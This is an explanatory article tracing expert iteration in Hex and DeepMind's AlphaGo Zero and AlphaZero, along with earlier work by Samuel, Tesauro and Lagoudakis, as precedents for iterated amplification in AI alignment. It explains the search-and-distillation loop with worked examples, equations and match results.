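# Expert iteration and AlphaZero as precedents for capability amplification

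## How a system can learn from its own search

Expert iteration and AlphaZero, both from 2017, are methods for training programs to play board games without human games to copy. A group at University College London developed expert iteration on the game of Hex, while DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero for Go and then AlphaZero for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The two groups independently arrived at the same training loop. A neural network quickly proposes moves. A slower search uses the network to look ahead through many possible continuations and find better moves than the network proposes alone. The network then trains on the moves the search found, and the next search uses the improved network.

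The loop matters outside games because it resembles a proposal by Paul Christiano, now known as iterated amplification, for training AI on tasks whose results no human can judge. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), set out the basic scheme in 2016, before the game systems appeared, and in October 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for it. He uses *amplification* for any procedure that calls a model many times to get better decisions than one call gives, and the search is an example. The training step is an example of *distillation*, which means training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower, stronger process. Whether this approach works on other tasks depends on what the game programs had that those tasks lack, which is easier to see in a game small enough to solve by hand.

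### The parts of the loop

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action in a situation a probability. In the systems discussed here it is usually a neural network, but a player who chooses moves by tossing a coin also has a policy. A *value function* estimates how well things will turn out from a situation, such as the chance that the player to move will win from a board position. It is always defined for a particular policy. For example, a chess position with a deep winning combination is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner who will miss it.

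A *simulator* predicts the situation that follows each action, so a program can try actions without committing to them. An *external objective* is a measure of success that does not depend on the model's own estimates. The rules of a board game supply both, which makes them easy to confuse, but one can exist without the other. A weather model, for example, predicts how the weather will change but includes no measure of which weather is good.

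*Imitation learning* trains a policy (the learner) to give a high probability to the moves another player (the teacher) chose in each position. This alone gives little reason to expect the learner to surpass its teacher. In the expert iteration loop introduced in 2017, the teacher is a search that uses the learner, so the teacher gets stronger whenever the learner does.

### Policy iteration on a pile of stones

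The loop derives from policy iteration, a standard method for finding good policies. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, describe policy iteration as two alternating steps. The first step computes the current policy's value function. The second improves the policy by looking one action ahead in every situation and choosing the action with the best value. If a table can hold every situation separately, repeating the two steps leads to the optimal policy.

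In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The starting policy chooses at random between the legal moves. Let V(n) be the chance that the player to move wins from a pile of n stones when both players follow this policy. A player who faces an empty pile has already lost, so V(0) = 0. A player who faces one stone takes it and wins, so V(1) = 1. With two or more stones, each move is worth one minus the opponent's chance of winning from the remaining pile, and V(n) is the average over the two moves: V(n) = 1 − ½[V(n−1) + V(n−2)].

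| Stones | Mover's chance under random play | Chance after taking one | Chance after taking two | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | take one |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | take two |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | take one |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.5 | take one |
| 5 | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.75 | take two |

The last column shows the improved policy. With one, two, four or five stones, it leaves either none or three. Leaving a multiple of three is the winning strategy for the whole game, because any move from a multiple of three lets the opponent restore one. One step of lookahead on the random player's results is enough to find this strategy, even though random play does not follow it. With three stones, every move loses against a good opponent, and taking one looks better only because a random opponent who faces two stones makes a mistake half the time.

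A player can now memorise the result and stop looking ahead. A table of five entries would cover these piles, but the rule is shorter and also covers piles the player has never seen. Ideally, a neural network would extract this kind of rule from its examples.

In a second round, both sides use the improved policy. The values for piles of 0 to 5 stones become 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Lookahead on these values picks the same moves as before at one, two, four and five stones, and at three stones both moves score zero. The policy has therefore reached a *fixed point*, at which the loop stops improving it.

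The first round is less reliable on larger piles, though. As the pile grows, the values under random play get closer to 0.5, and at 14 stones the lookahead makes a mistake. The chance of winning under random play is 0.5056 after leaving 13 and 0.5054 after leaving 12, so the lookahead leaves 13, which loses. The second round corrects this, because the improved player, playing against itself, always wins from 13 and always loses from 12. Once a policy plays correctly on every pile up to some size, its values there are exactly 0 or 1, so the next lookahead must be correct on the pile one stone larger. Correct play therefore extends upwards from the empty pile by at least one stone a round. The rule about the last stone fixes the zero in the first row, so this process doesn't start from an estimate.

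### Searching when no table is large enough

Nobody can write out such a table for Go. A program can instead estimate a position's value by playing it to the end many times under some policy and averaging the results. Backgammon players call this a rollout. Plain rollouts follow the same policy regardless of the results, so they keep exploring replies that earlier simulations have shown to be bad.

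Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, uses the results of earlier simulations to guide later ones. It builds a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it has tried, by repeating four steps. It *selects* a path down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. When the path leaves the tree, it *expands* the tree by adding the new position. It *evaluates* that position with either a rollout or a neural network that estimates its value. Then it *backs up* the estimate, updating the visit count and average result of every move along the path. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has explored most.

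MCTS acts as a *policy improvement operator*, a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) describes expert iteration as a version of approximate policy iteration in which a network (the apprentice) imitates the search (the expert). The search looks several moves ahead, while the classical method looks only one move ahead. The method is approximate because a network, unlike a table with a separate entry for each position, can get one position wrong while learning another.

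The usual measure of the improvement is the Elo rating, in which only differences have meaning. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available game points, with a draw counting as half a point. A rating lead of 100 gives an expected score of about 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives about 91 per cent, or ten wins for each loss if there are no draws. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, so a rating of 2,000 in one paper may not represent the same strength as 2,000 in another.

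Anthony and colleagues used this scale in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They compared networks playing alone with the same networks given 800 search iterations a move. In one training run on a 9×9 board, MCTS added 481 points to the network from epoch 10 of 450, 244 points to the network from epoch 230, and 171 points to the final one. By the formula, those leads correspond to winning about 94, 80 and 73 per cent of games against the same network without search. One would expect the gain to shrink as the loop approaches a fixed point, although part of the decline may reflect how little room strong players have to improve on such a small board. Even at the end, the search found moves that the network had not learned to play.

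### The loop before 2017

Game programs have long paired a search with a function that scores positions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Getting the scoring function to learn from the search took longer. The IBM researcher Arthur Samuel made an early and unusually complete attempt with his checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959). The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, and backed the scores up to the present position, assuming each side would choose its best move.

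In one version, Samuel's program stored positions from its games with their backed-up scores. If a later search of three moves ended on a stored position, the stored score already reflected three further moves, so the search effectively looked six moves ahead. In a second version, the program adjusted the weights in its scoring function to bring the current position's score closer to the score that lookahead produced. Samuel saw a problem with this, since the scoring function could be judged only by using that same function. He relied on the fact that errors in the score matter less the further ahead the program looks.

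Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage so that his checkers program could not change it through learning. He observed that if the sign of this weight were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and keep getting better at it. For self-play, he split the program into two players, Alpha, which learned during a game, and Beta, which did not. If Alpha won or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received Alpha's scoring system. After a number of failures, usually three, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights. Storing positions alone produced what Samuel called a better-than-average novice.

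Experiments in backgammon measured the benefit of search more cleanly. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, had built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned through self-play to estimate the outcome of a position. Galperin (1994) introduced rollouts to improve a backgammon policy during play, and two years later he and Tesauro tested the idea on players of very different strength. For each candidate move, the program played the game out many times, with an existing player choosing the moves for both sides, and then picked the candidate with the best average result. Tesauro and Galperin called this a single step of policy iteration.

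Rollouts greatly improved their weak players. One simple network lost 0.52 points a game to TD-Gammon without lookahead. When the network used rollouts, it lost only 0.01, which is roughly level play. They had expected some improvement from theory, which didn't specify how much, and the size of the gain surprised them. Rollouts also reduced the average loss per decision of a player that moved at random from 0.330 points to 0.131. For TD-Gammon itself, they stopped each rollout after seven steps and used the network's own estimate of the position reached, which reduced the loss from 0.0120 to 0.0018. They estimated that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006. They acknowledged that the TD-Gammon result deserves some suspicion, because the moves were graded using rollouts by the same network.

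A single decision by full rollouts required about a million decisions by the underlying player, and the improvement disappeared when the search stopped because the network had not changed. Tesauro and Galperin were therefore also investigating ways to train a network on the rollout results. One was to teach it that a position is worth as much as the best move the rollouts had found there. This would have let the system learn from its own search, but their published experiments cover only the search. According to Bertsekas (2024), the 1996 version of TD-Gammon learned offline by a form of approximate policy iteration and used shortened rollouts during play.

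Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr of Duke University did close the loop between search and learning, outside board games. In *Reinforcement Learning as Classification* (2003) and a companion paper of the same year, the learning step is ordinary classification. The program takes a sample of situations, uses rollouts to find the best action in each, and trains a classifier to predict that action from the situation. The classifier becomes the new policy, and the next rollouts follow it. The simulator can be a black box that takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation and a reward.

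Starting from random actions, the method in Lagoudakis and Parr's *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers* learned to balance a simulated pendulum in one or two rounds with about 200 sampled situations. Riding a simulated bicycle to a target a kilometre away was harder. It took about 5,000 situations when the researchers sampled them uniformly, and as few as 1,000 when they sampled the situations that the improved policy would itself encounter. An apprentice of limited capacity gains most from training on the situations it will encounter. Lagoudakis and Parr also acknowledge that the approximation removes the guarantee of steady improvement. They suggest stopping when performance no longer rises, when two successive policies are similar, or when the policies begin to repeat in a cycle, though only the first criterion measures how well the policy performs.

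This raises three questions about every later system. Does the amplified system outperform the model inside it because of more computation, a simulator, real outcomes, or some mixture of these? How much of that advantage does the distilled model keep without the search, and in which situations? What evidence shows that the loop is learning the intended task, given that a checkers policy can converge on giving its pieces away as well as on winning?

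## Expert iteration in the game of Hex

Hex is hard to play well but takes little compute to simulate, which makes it convenient for testing the loop. Two players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell of a rhombus made of hexagons. One tries to link the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to link the left and right edges. Stones never move, and a full board always contains exactly one winning chain, so no game ends in a draw. The winner on a full board doesn't depend on the order in which the stones were placed, so a program can finish a game by filling the empty cells at random and checking once for the chain.

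In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) drew their picture of learning from dual-process theory, which holds that people think both by quick intuition and by slow, deliberate reasoning. Their blog post *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning* explains the comparison with a chess player who studies alone, slowly working through a position to find out which moves hold up. When she meets a similar position in a blitz game, with seconds to decide, the good moves occur to her at once. Her improved intuition also makes her next study session more productive, because she considers fewer bad moves. The apprentice corresponds to the player at blitz speed. The expert is the same player, except that she has time to use the rules of the game to work out where moves lead.

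### The algorithm line by line

The first expert is plain MCTS, with no network to guide it. Each round of expert iteration (ExIt for short) then has four steps:

1. Sample positions by letting the current apprentice play against itself.
2. Run the expert's search from each sampled position and record which moves it prefers.
3. Train a new apprentice to predict those preferences from the position.
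4. Build a new expert by putting the new apprentice inside the search.

The apprentice plays the games in step 1 because it is fast, and because it needs to learn good moves for the positions it reaches. Neighbouring positions in a game are similar, so Anthony, Tian and Barber kept only one from each game. Step 2 takes most of the computing time. On their 9×9 board, each recorded preference required 10,000 simulations, but the searches are independent, so many machines can share the work.

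Step 3 turns the results of separate searches into general skill, as the multiple-of-three rule did for the piles of stones. Step 4 changes only the network inside the search procedure, so it involves no learning.

### Copying the visit counts

The obvious thing for the apprentice to copy is the move the search finally chose. Let π(a|s) be the probability the apprentice gives to move a in position s, and let a* be the chosen move. Training then minimises −log π(a*|s), a penalty that grows as the apprentice gives the chosen move less probability. But the search has more to offer than its final choice. If n(s,a) is the number of simulations that tried move a, and n(s) is the total, the fractions n(s,a)/n(s) form a policy of their own. Training on this target minimises

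−Σₐ [n(s,a)/n(s)] log π(a|s).

Suppose the search gives 4,900 of its 10,000 simulations to one move, 4,700 to a second, and spreads the remaining 400 across other moves. If the apprentice learns to copy only the chosen move, training penalises it equally for favouring the second move and for favouring one that the search tried only three times. With visit counts, the two leading moves get targets of 0.49 and 0.47, so the penalty for confusing them is small. A network of limited capacity can then concentrate on positions where one move was clearly ahead in the search. The network also learns from the visit counts how to rank moves that the current expert never plays, and the next expert will use those rankings.

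Anthony, Tian and Barber trained one network on each target. The two networks predicted the expert's chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. That corresponds to an expected score of about 57 per cent against the other, a modest gain from information the search had already produced.

After further training on positions it had generated itself, the visit-count network played about as well as its teacher, plain MCTS. It won 87 of their 162 games, or 54 per cent, which is within the range expected by chance between equal players. The network evaluated each position once, while MCTS ran 10,000 simulations. In this case distillation kept nearly all of the expert's playing strength, although an even match result doesn't show that the two were equally good in every kind of position.

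### Putting the apprentice back into the search

Plain MCTS decides which move to try next with a formula called UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". If r(s,a) is the total reward from simulations that tried move a, and c sets how much the search explores, then

UCT(s,a) = r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c√[log n(s)/n(s,a)].

The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is larger for moves the search has neglected. Anthony, Tian and Barber added a bonus from the apprentice, so that the search picks the move with the highest value of

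UCT(s,a) + w π(a|s)/(n(s,a) + 1),

with the weight w set to 100.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average result can never exceed 1. A move to which the apprentice gives a probability of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, which outweighs everything else. The bonus falls to 0.5 after 99 visits and 0.05 after 999. So the search first divides simulations among moves roughly in proportion to the apprentice's probabilities, and later relies mainly on the simulation results. If the apprentice favors a bad move, the search wastes some simulations on it but can still choose another. The exploration term can also lead the search to try a good move to which the apprentice gave a low probability, though this may take a long time.

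Search guided by the best imitation-trained network won 97 per cent of its games against plain MCTS with the same number of simulations. Because evaluating a network takes time, a referee for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2017, asked how the guided search would do with equal time per move. The final paper answers this indirectly. The network made the search about half as fast, but doubling the number of simulations for plain MCTS let it win only 56 per cent of games against the version with the usual number. By the Elo formula, 97 per cent is a lead of about 600 points and 56 per cent a lead of about 40. Extra computation during the game therefore explains very little of the improvement, most of which came from computation done beforehand, in the many searches that had trained the apprentice.

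Another referee complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the method needs a model of its environment and so lacks one of the attractions of reinforcement learning methods that learn from experience alone. This isn't a problem in Hex, because the rules of the game provide the model.

### Learning from search and learning from wins

Anthony, Tian and Barber mainly compared ExIt with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that DeepMind had used to train a network in the original AlphaGo. In REINFORCE, the network plays against itself, and training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The method doesn't use search, so training has to find good plans as well as store them in the network. They started both methods from the same imitation-trained network and left out value networks so that the policy networks had the same design. ExIt produced stronger policies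 in less training time and improved steadily from round to round.

"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" gives two explanations for why ExIt outperformed REINFORCE. The first is that imitation is generally easier than reinforcement learning, since the apprentice gets a specific target for each position instead of one result for a whole game. The paper also suggests that search produces more robust advice. Under REINFORCE, a move looks good if it beats the single opponent the network is playing. MCTS recommends a move only if it finds no strong reply, so the apprentice in effect learns to play against many opponents. The second explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't separate it from the first, because ExIt had both advantages.

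ExIt also performed better when it reused earlier training data. The batch version discarded all earlier data at every round. Two online versions outperformed it, one that kept a buffer of the most recent expert moves and one that kept everything while adding exponentially more data from newer experts. Old data comes from weaker experts, but searches take so much computation that discarding their results is worse.

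A longer training run added a value network, which estimated the chance that the apprentice, playing without search, would win from a given position. The search could use this estimate alongside its simulations, and both expert and apprentice became stronger than in a run without it. Later apprentices in these runs, still playing without search, comfortably beat the search-based experts that had trained earlier apprentices.

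Beating its own earlier versions is weak evidence of a program's general skill, so the group also tested the final program against MoHex. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009 using MCTS and a good deal of hand-built knowledge, whereas ExIt had learned from the rules alone. With 10,000 simulations per move, ExIt won 75.3 per cent of games against MoHex 1.0 with the same number, and 59.3 per cent when MoHex had 100,000. It won 55.6 per cent when MoHex had four seconds per move and its endgame solver switched on.

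These wins came against an old version of MoHex. In the blog post, the group describes MoHex as the best known machine player and cites the paper on MoHex 2.0. But in the abstract of the final paper, the group claims only a win over MoHex 1.0, "the most recent Olympiad Champion player to be publicly released". MoHex 2.0 was stronger, and the 2017 experiments don't show whether ExIt would have beaten it.

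### What limits each round

Anthony, Tian and Barber identify two limits on how fast the apprentice can learn. One is the gap between the apprentice and the expert built from it, because the apprentice can learn little from a search that barely improves on its own play. The other is how much of that gap imitation closes. If the expert is 200 Elo points above the current apprentice and the new apprentice ends up 50 points below the expert, the apprentice has improved by 150 points. A slower search might widen the gap but would leave time for fewer training examples, so the strongest available expert is not always the best choice.

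A later analysis gives the same division a mathematical form. Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, study methods that alternate between a fast policy and a slow one, with ExIt and AlphaGo Zero as examples. They write J for a policy's expected total cost, so lower is better, and bound the change from one fast policy to the next:

J(new) − J(old) ≤ βε/(1−γ)² − |A|/(1−γ) − Δ.

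Here Δ is how much better the slow policy performs than the old fast one. A measures how the new fast policy's actions compare with the slow policy's, on average, in the situations the old fast policy visits. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later costs count. The remaining term is a penalty for changing the policy, since the new policy will reach situations missing from its training data. The penalty grows with β, the cap on how much the policy may change in one round, and with ε, the largest difference a single step can make.

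When β is small, the bound guarantees an improvement of roughly Δ plus the contribution of the imitation step, which is never negative if the fast policy is flexible enough to reproduce the slow one. A network that can't reproduce it may lose part of Δ, which is the second of the limits in Hex. The Hex experiments did not cap how much the network changed each round, so the theorem explains why the loop tends to work but does not guarantee that it will.

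### The same loop with a fixed expert

The practice of training on positions the apprentice itself reaches comes from DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger addresses a problem with learning only from a teacher's own performances. A good driver rarely drifts off the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to get back on it. After one mistake, the learner is in a situation it hasn't been trained on, where it makes more mistakes.

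If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher encounters, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. For 40 decisions and an error rate of 1 per cent, that comes to 16 mistakes. If the learner had the same error rate in the situations it encounters itself, it would average only 0.4 mistakes. DAgger aims to lower the error rate in the learner's own situations. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reaches with the correct action, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. In one test, Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner as the expert to train a policy to play Super Mario Bros.

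Online ExIt does the same, except that it also rebuilds the expert at every round. Without that step the expert stays fixed, and the algorithm reduces to DAgger. This simpler procedure produced the network that matched plain MCTS. More rounds with the same expert might have corrected some of the network's remaining errors, but probably wouldn't have made it much stronger than the expert. The later gains depended on using the network in the search.

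### Replacing the search tree

Expert iteration can use an expert other than MCTS. A search tree keeps a separate tally for each position, which is useful only if simulations return to the same positions often enough. They seldom do in problems with a vast number of actions or with random events such as dice rolls. Anthony and colleagues proposed Policy Gradient Search for such cases in a 2019 paper. This method replaces the tallies with a temporary change to the network.

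At the start of each game, the program copies the apprentice's policy network. Each simulation plays a limited number of moves drawn from this copy, and the value network scores the resulting position. A REINFORCE update then makes those moves more likely if the score is good and less likely if it is bad, so the next simulation follows an improved policy. To save time, the updates change only the part of the network that turns its analysis of the board into move probabilities. REINFORCE had trained the apprentice less effectively than ExIt, but here it serves as the expert, adapting the network to one game at a time.

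The group compared Policy Gradient Search with MCTS and with a simpler search whose simulations always follow the unmodified apprentice. They used six networks, five for a 9×9 board and one for 13×13. On average, it was about 65 Elo points stronger than the simpler search and about 20 points weaker than MCTS.

Differences of this size added up when each search served as the expert for a whole training run. On the 9×9 board, the program trained with Policy Gradient Search beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273, while the one trained with the simpler search lost to it by 540 to 108. These results put the two programs about 335 Elo points apart. Training with MCTS still produced the strongest networks, but the group had chosen a poor learning rate for the updates inside Policy Gradient Search and expected a better one to narrow the difference.

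The win over MoHex 2.0 has limits, since tournaments use larger boards and other researchers had already worked out how to win from the start on a 9×9 board. The experiments also did not test the method on the problems that motivated it. Hex has no random events and few enough moves for MCTS to work well, and the group left games of chance and continuous actions to later work.

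## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. DeepMind's first Go programs learned from human play. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, had a policy network that learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. It also had a value network that learned to predict who would win when the policy network played itself. MCTS combined both networks with rollouts. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the 18-time international champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, was similar, but DeepMind trained its value network on games played by the full program, including search, and repeated this several times. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues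 (2017) call this training method an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero starts from random play, uses no human games, and learns both its moves and its value estimates from games played with search.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own games

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. The input is the current board position, the previous seven positions, and whose turn it is. The first output is a probability p for each possible move, including passing. The second is a value v between −1 and +1, where +1 means the player to move is certain to win.

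In self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations before every move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each position s in the tree, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. P(s,a), the prior, is the network's probability for the move. N(s,a) and N(s) are visit counts and c controls exploration, as in the Hex formulas. The prior again matters less as visits accumulate. The network evaluates each new position once, without rollouts. Unless a simulation reaches the end of the game, all its information about who is winning comes from the network.

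The visit counts then give the search's own policy, π(a), which is proportional to N(s,a) raised to the power 1/τ. With the temperature τ at 1, π is each move's share of the visits. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most visited move. The program uses τ = 1 for the first 30 moves so that its games vary, and afterwards plays the most visited move.

At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game then gets a result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training draws positions from the latest 500,000 games and minimises

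(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term trains the network's value estimate to match the game's actual result, which the rules determine. The second term trains its move probabilities to match the search's, as visit-count training did in Hex. The last term penalises large values of the network's parameters θ, and k sets the strength of the penalty.

### One position from search to training target

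Suppose that Black, early in a game, has only three moves to consider. All the numbers below are invented, with c set to 2.

| Move | Network's probability | Average value Q | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 320 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1,200 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 80 | 0.05 |

The network gives A the highest prior probability, so A gets most of the early visits. B leads to better positions, so the search gradually shifts towards it. After 1,600 visits, the selection formula gives A a score of 0.10 + 2 × 0.60 × 40/321 = 0.25, and B and C also score 0.25. The scores even out because each visit to a move lowers its bonus, which brings its score closer to the others.

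The network should now learn the probabilities 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. With its current output, the policy term of the loss is −(0.20 ln 0.60 + 0.75 ln 0.30 + 0.05 ln 0.10), or 1.12, and it would fall to 0.69 if the output matched the target exactly. If the network estimated the position's value at 0.10 and Black went on to win, the value term is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and training will raise the estimate. One win is weak evidence, since White may have blundered later, but these errors tend to average out over millions of games.

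If the Q values are right, a player following the network's probabilities can expect 0.144 from this position, and one following the target can expect 0.200. So the search has improved the policy, according to its own estimates. But most of those estimates came from the value output, which only the results of finished games can correct.

### Noise, a test and a rule for resigning

If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search may never try it, and the network may never learn that it is good. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the root during self-play: P(s,a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a). The noise η is a random probability distribution, usually concentrated on a few moves. If a move has a probability of 0.0001 and receives noise of 0.2, its prior rises to about 0.05. The search will then try the move but can still reject it.

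After every 1,000 training steps, the new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, with both using search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent. An equally strong network would win that many games by luck only about 2 per cent of the time. The best version produced the training games, 25,000 per round.

To save time, the program resigned games that it judged clearly lost. Its own estimate, rather than the rules, then decided the result, so training could reinforce a mistaken estimate. Silver and colleagues therefore disabled resignation in a tenth of the games and used those games to set the resignation threshold, so that fewer than 5 per cent of resignations would be in games the program could have won.

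### Where the playing strength came from

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs) against AlphaGo Lee's 48. A second run with a network twice as deep lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move, which gave these Elo ratings:

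| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, the network plays its most probable move. It came within 90 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors, so training had put a great deal of skill into a single evaluation. Search still added 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, but that figure is extrapolated from results against players in between, and no match could confirm it. The gap is far larger than the 171 points that search added to the final network in the Hex experiment on a 9×9 board. Even after 40 days of training, the network's first choice of move lacked most of what a search could find in a Go position.

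AlphaGo Master is the closest comparison to AlphaGo Zero for judging the effect of human data. It used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept the hand-built features and rollouts of AlphaGo Lee. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 and, according to Silver and Hassabis (2017), also beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 in a 100-game match. Human knowledge was evidently unnecessary for reaching this level, but the match doesn't establish whether it did any harm, because the two programs differ in several ways.

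Silver and colleagues tested the value of human games more directly by training a network of the same design on them. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves, while the self-play network from the three-day run predicted 49.0 per cent. But when both used search, the self-play program beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn. Accuracy at predicting expert moves is thus a poor guide to playing strength once a program has another way to find good moves.

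Weaker value estimates may be part of the explanation, along with the choice of moves, because they would have made the human-trained program's search worse. To stop the human-trained network from memorising the results of its games, Silver and colleagues gave the value term in its training loss only a hundredth of its usual weight. The paper's text says this network predicted the winners of professional games better than the self-play network did, but its table of errors shows the reverse, with a mean squared error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-play network.

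Network design also mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and gave each the same search. Performance rose by more than 600 Elo points when they replaced AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional design with a residual one, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A good part of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee may therefore have come from the better network rather than the loop. None of these comparisons removed search from training, so the paper has no equivalent of the Hex experiment that compared ExIt with REINFORCE.

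The program also learned in an unusual order. After three hours it chased captures like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and keeping groups of stones alive. It learned ladders much later. These are capturing sequences that can run across the board, and human players learn them early. A single rating may not reveal such gaps, as later attacks on Go programs showed.

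### AlphaZero's changes, and chess and shogi

AlphaZero was a test of whether AlphaGo Zero's method depended on features of Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training positions from each one. Chess and shogi lack this symmetry, and they suit convolutional networks less well because pieces can move right across the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that doesn't use symmetry and whose value output estimates the expected result, counting a draw as 0. Training used 800 simulations per move, and nearly all settings were the same for the three games, apart from the exploration noise, which was scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

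AlphaZero also dropped AlphaGo Zero's rule that a new network had to win 55 per cent of its games against the current best before it could be used for self-play. Instead, it updates one network continually and always uses the latest version. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, report similar performance in all their independent training runs, so the 55 per cent rule apparently wasn't what had kept training stable. The Hex group had also trained without such a test.

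The opponents in chess and shogi were Stockfish and Elmo, both champion programs with scoring functions that people had refined by hand. The two papers report separate matches:

| Game | Opponent | 2017 preprint (100 games) | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2 per cent |
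| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61 per cent |

The preprint's matches allowed one minute per move. In the later matches, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of hardware used in the computer chess world championship. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings. It scored 57 per cent in the 1,000-game match, a lead of only about 50 Elo points, because so many games between strong chess programs end in draws.

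AlphaZero trained for nine hours on chess, playing 44 million games on 5,000 TPUs. A single TPU would have needed about five years to play them.

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero does far more computation on each position and ran on different chips, so the two programs weren't matched on computation, but the result shows how much a good network can narrow a search.

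The preprint also suggests why MCTS works well with a neural network. Stockfish and Elmo use alpha-beta search, which scores a position by assuming that each side will choose its best move, as Samuel's checkers program did. If the network badly overrates one position deep in the tree, alpha-beta search tends to select that position and carry the error up to the root. MCTS averages many evaluations, so errors in different directions partly cancel. This explanation is plausible, but AlphaZero's matches don't test it, because the programs differed in both scoring function and search. Averaging also can't remove errors that the network makes in the same direction throughout part of the tree.

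### The same loop at a different scale

An appendix to *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* compares AlphaGo Zero with the Hex program:

| | ExIt in Hex | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Player of the training games | Network alone | Network with search |
| Positions kept | One from each game | All |
| Value target | Results of the network playing alone | Results of the network playing with search |
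| Evaluation during search | Rollouts, later combined with a value network | Value network only |
| Exploration | A term in the selection formula | Noise added to the priors |
| Starting point | Imitation of plain MCTS | Random network |
| Network | 13 convolutional layers | Residual network of up to 79 layers |
| Test for a new network | None | More than 55 per cent of 400 games |

The largest difference is that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times more computation in training than the Hex program, which explains some of the other differences. Results from games played with search make a better value target because they reflect how the full program will play, but the Hex group didn't have the computation to generate enough of those games. The group also lacked the computation to test each new network, and found no need to. The loop worked at both scales and with either set of choices, so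 its success doesn't seem to depend on any one of these details.

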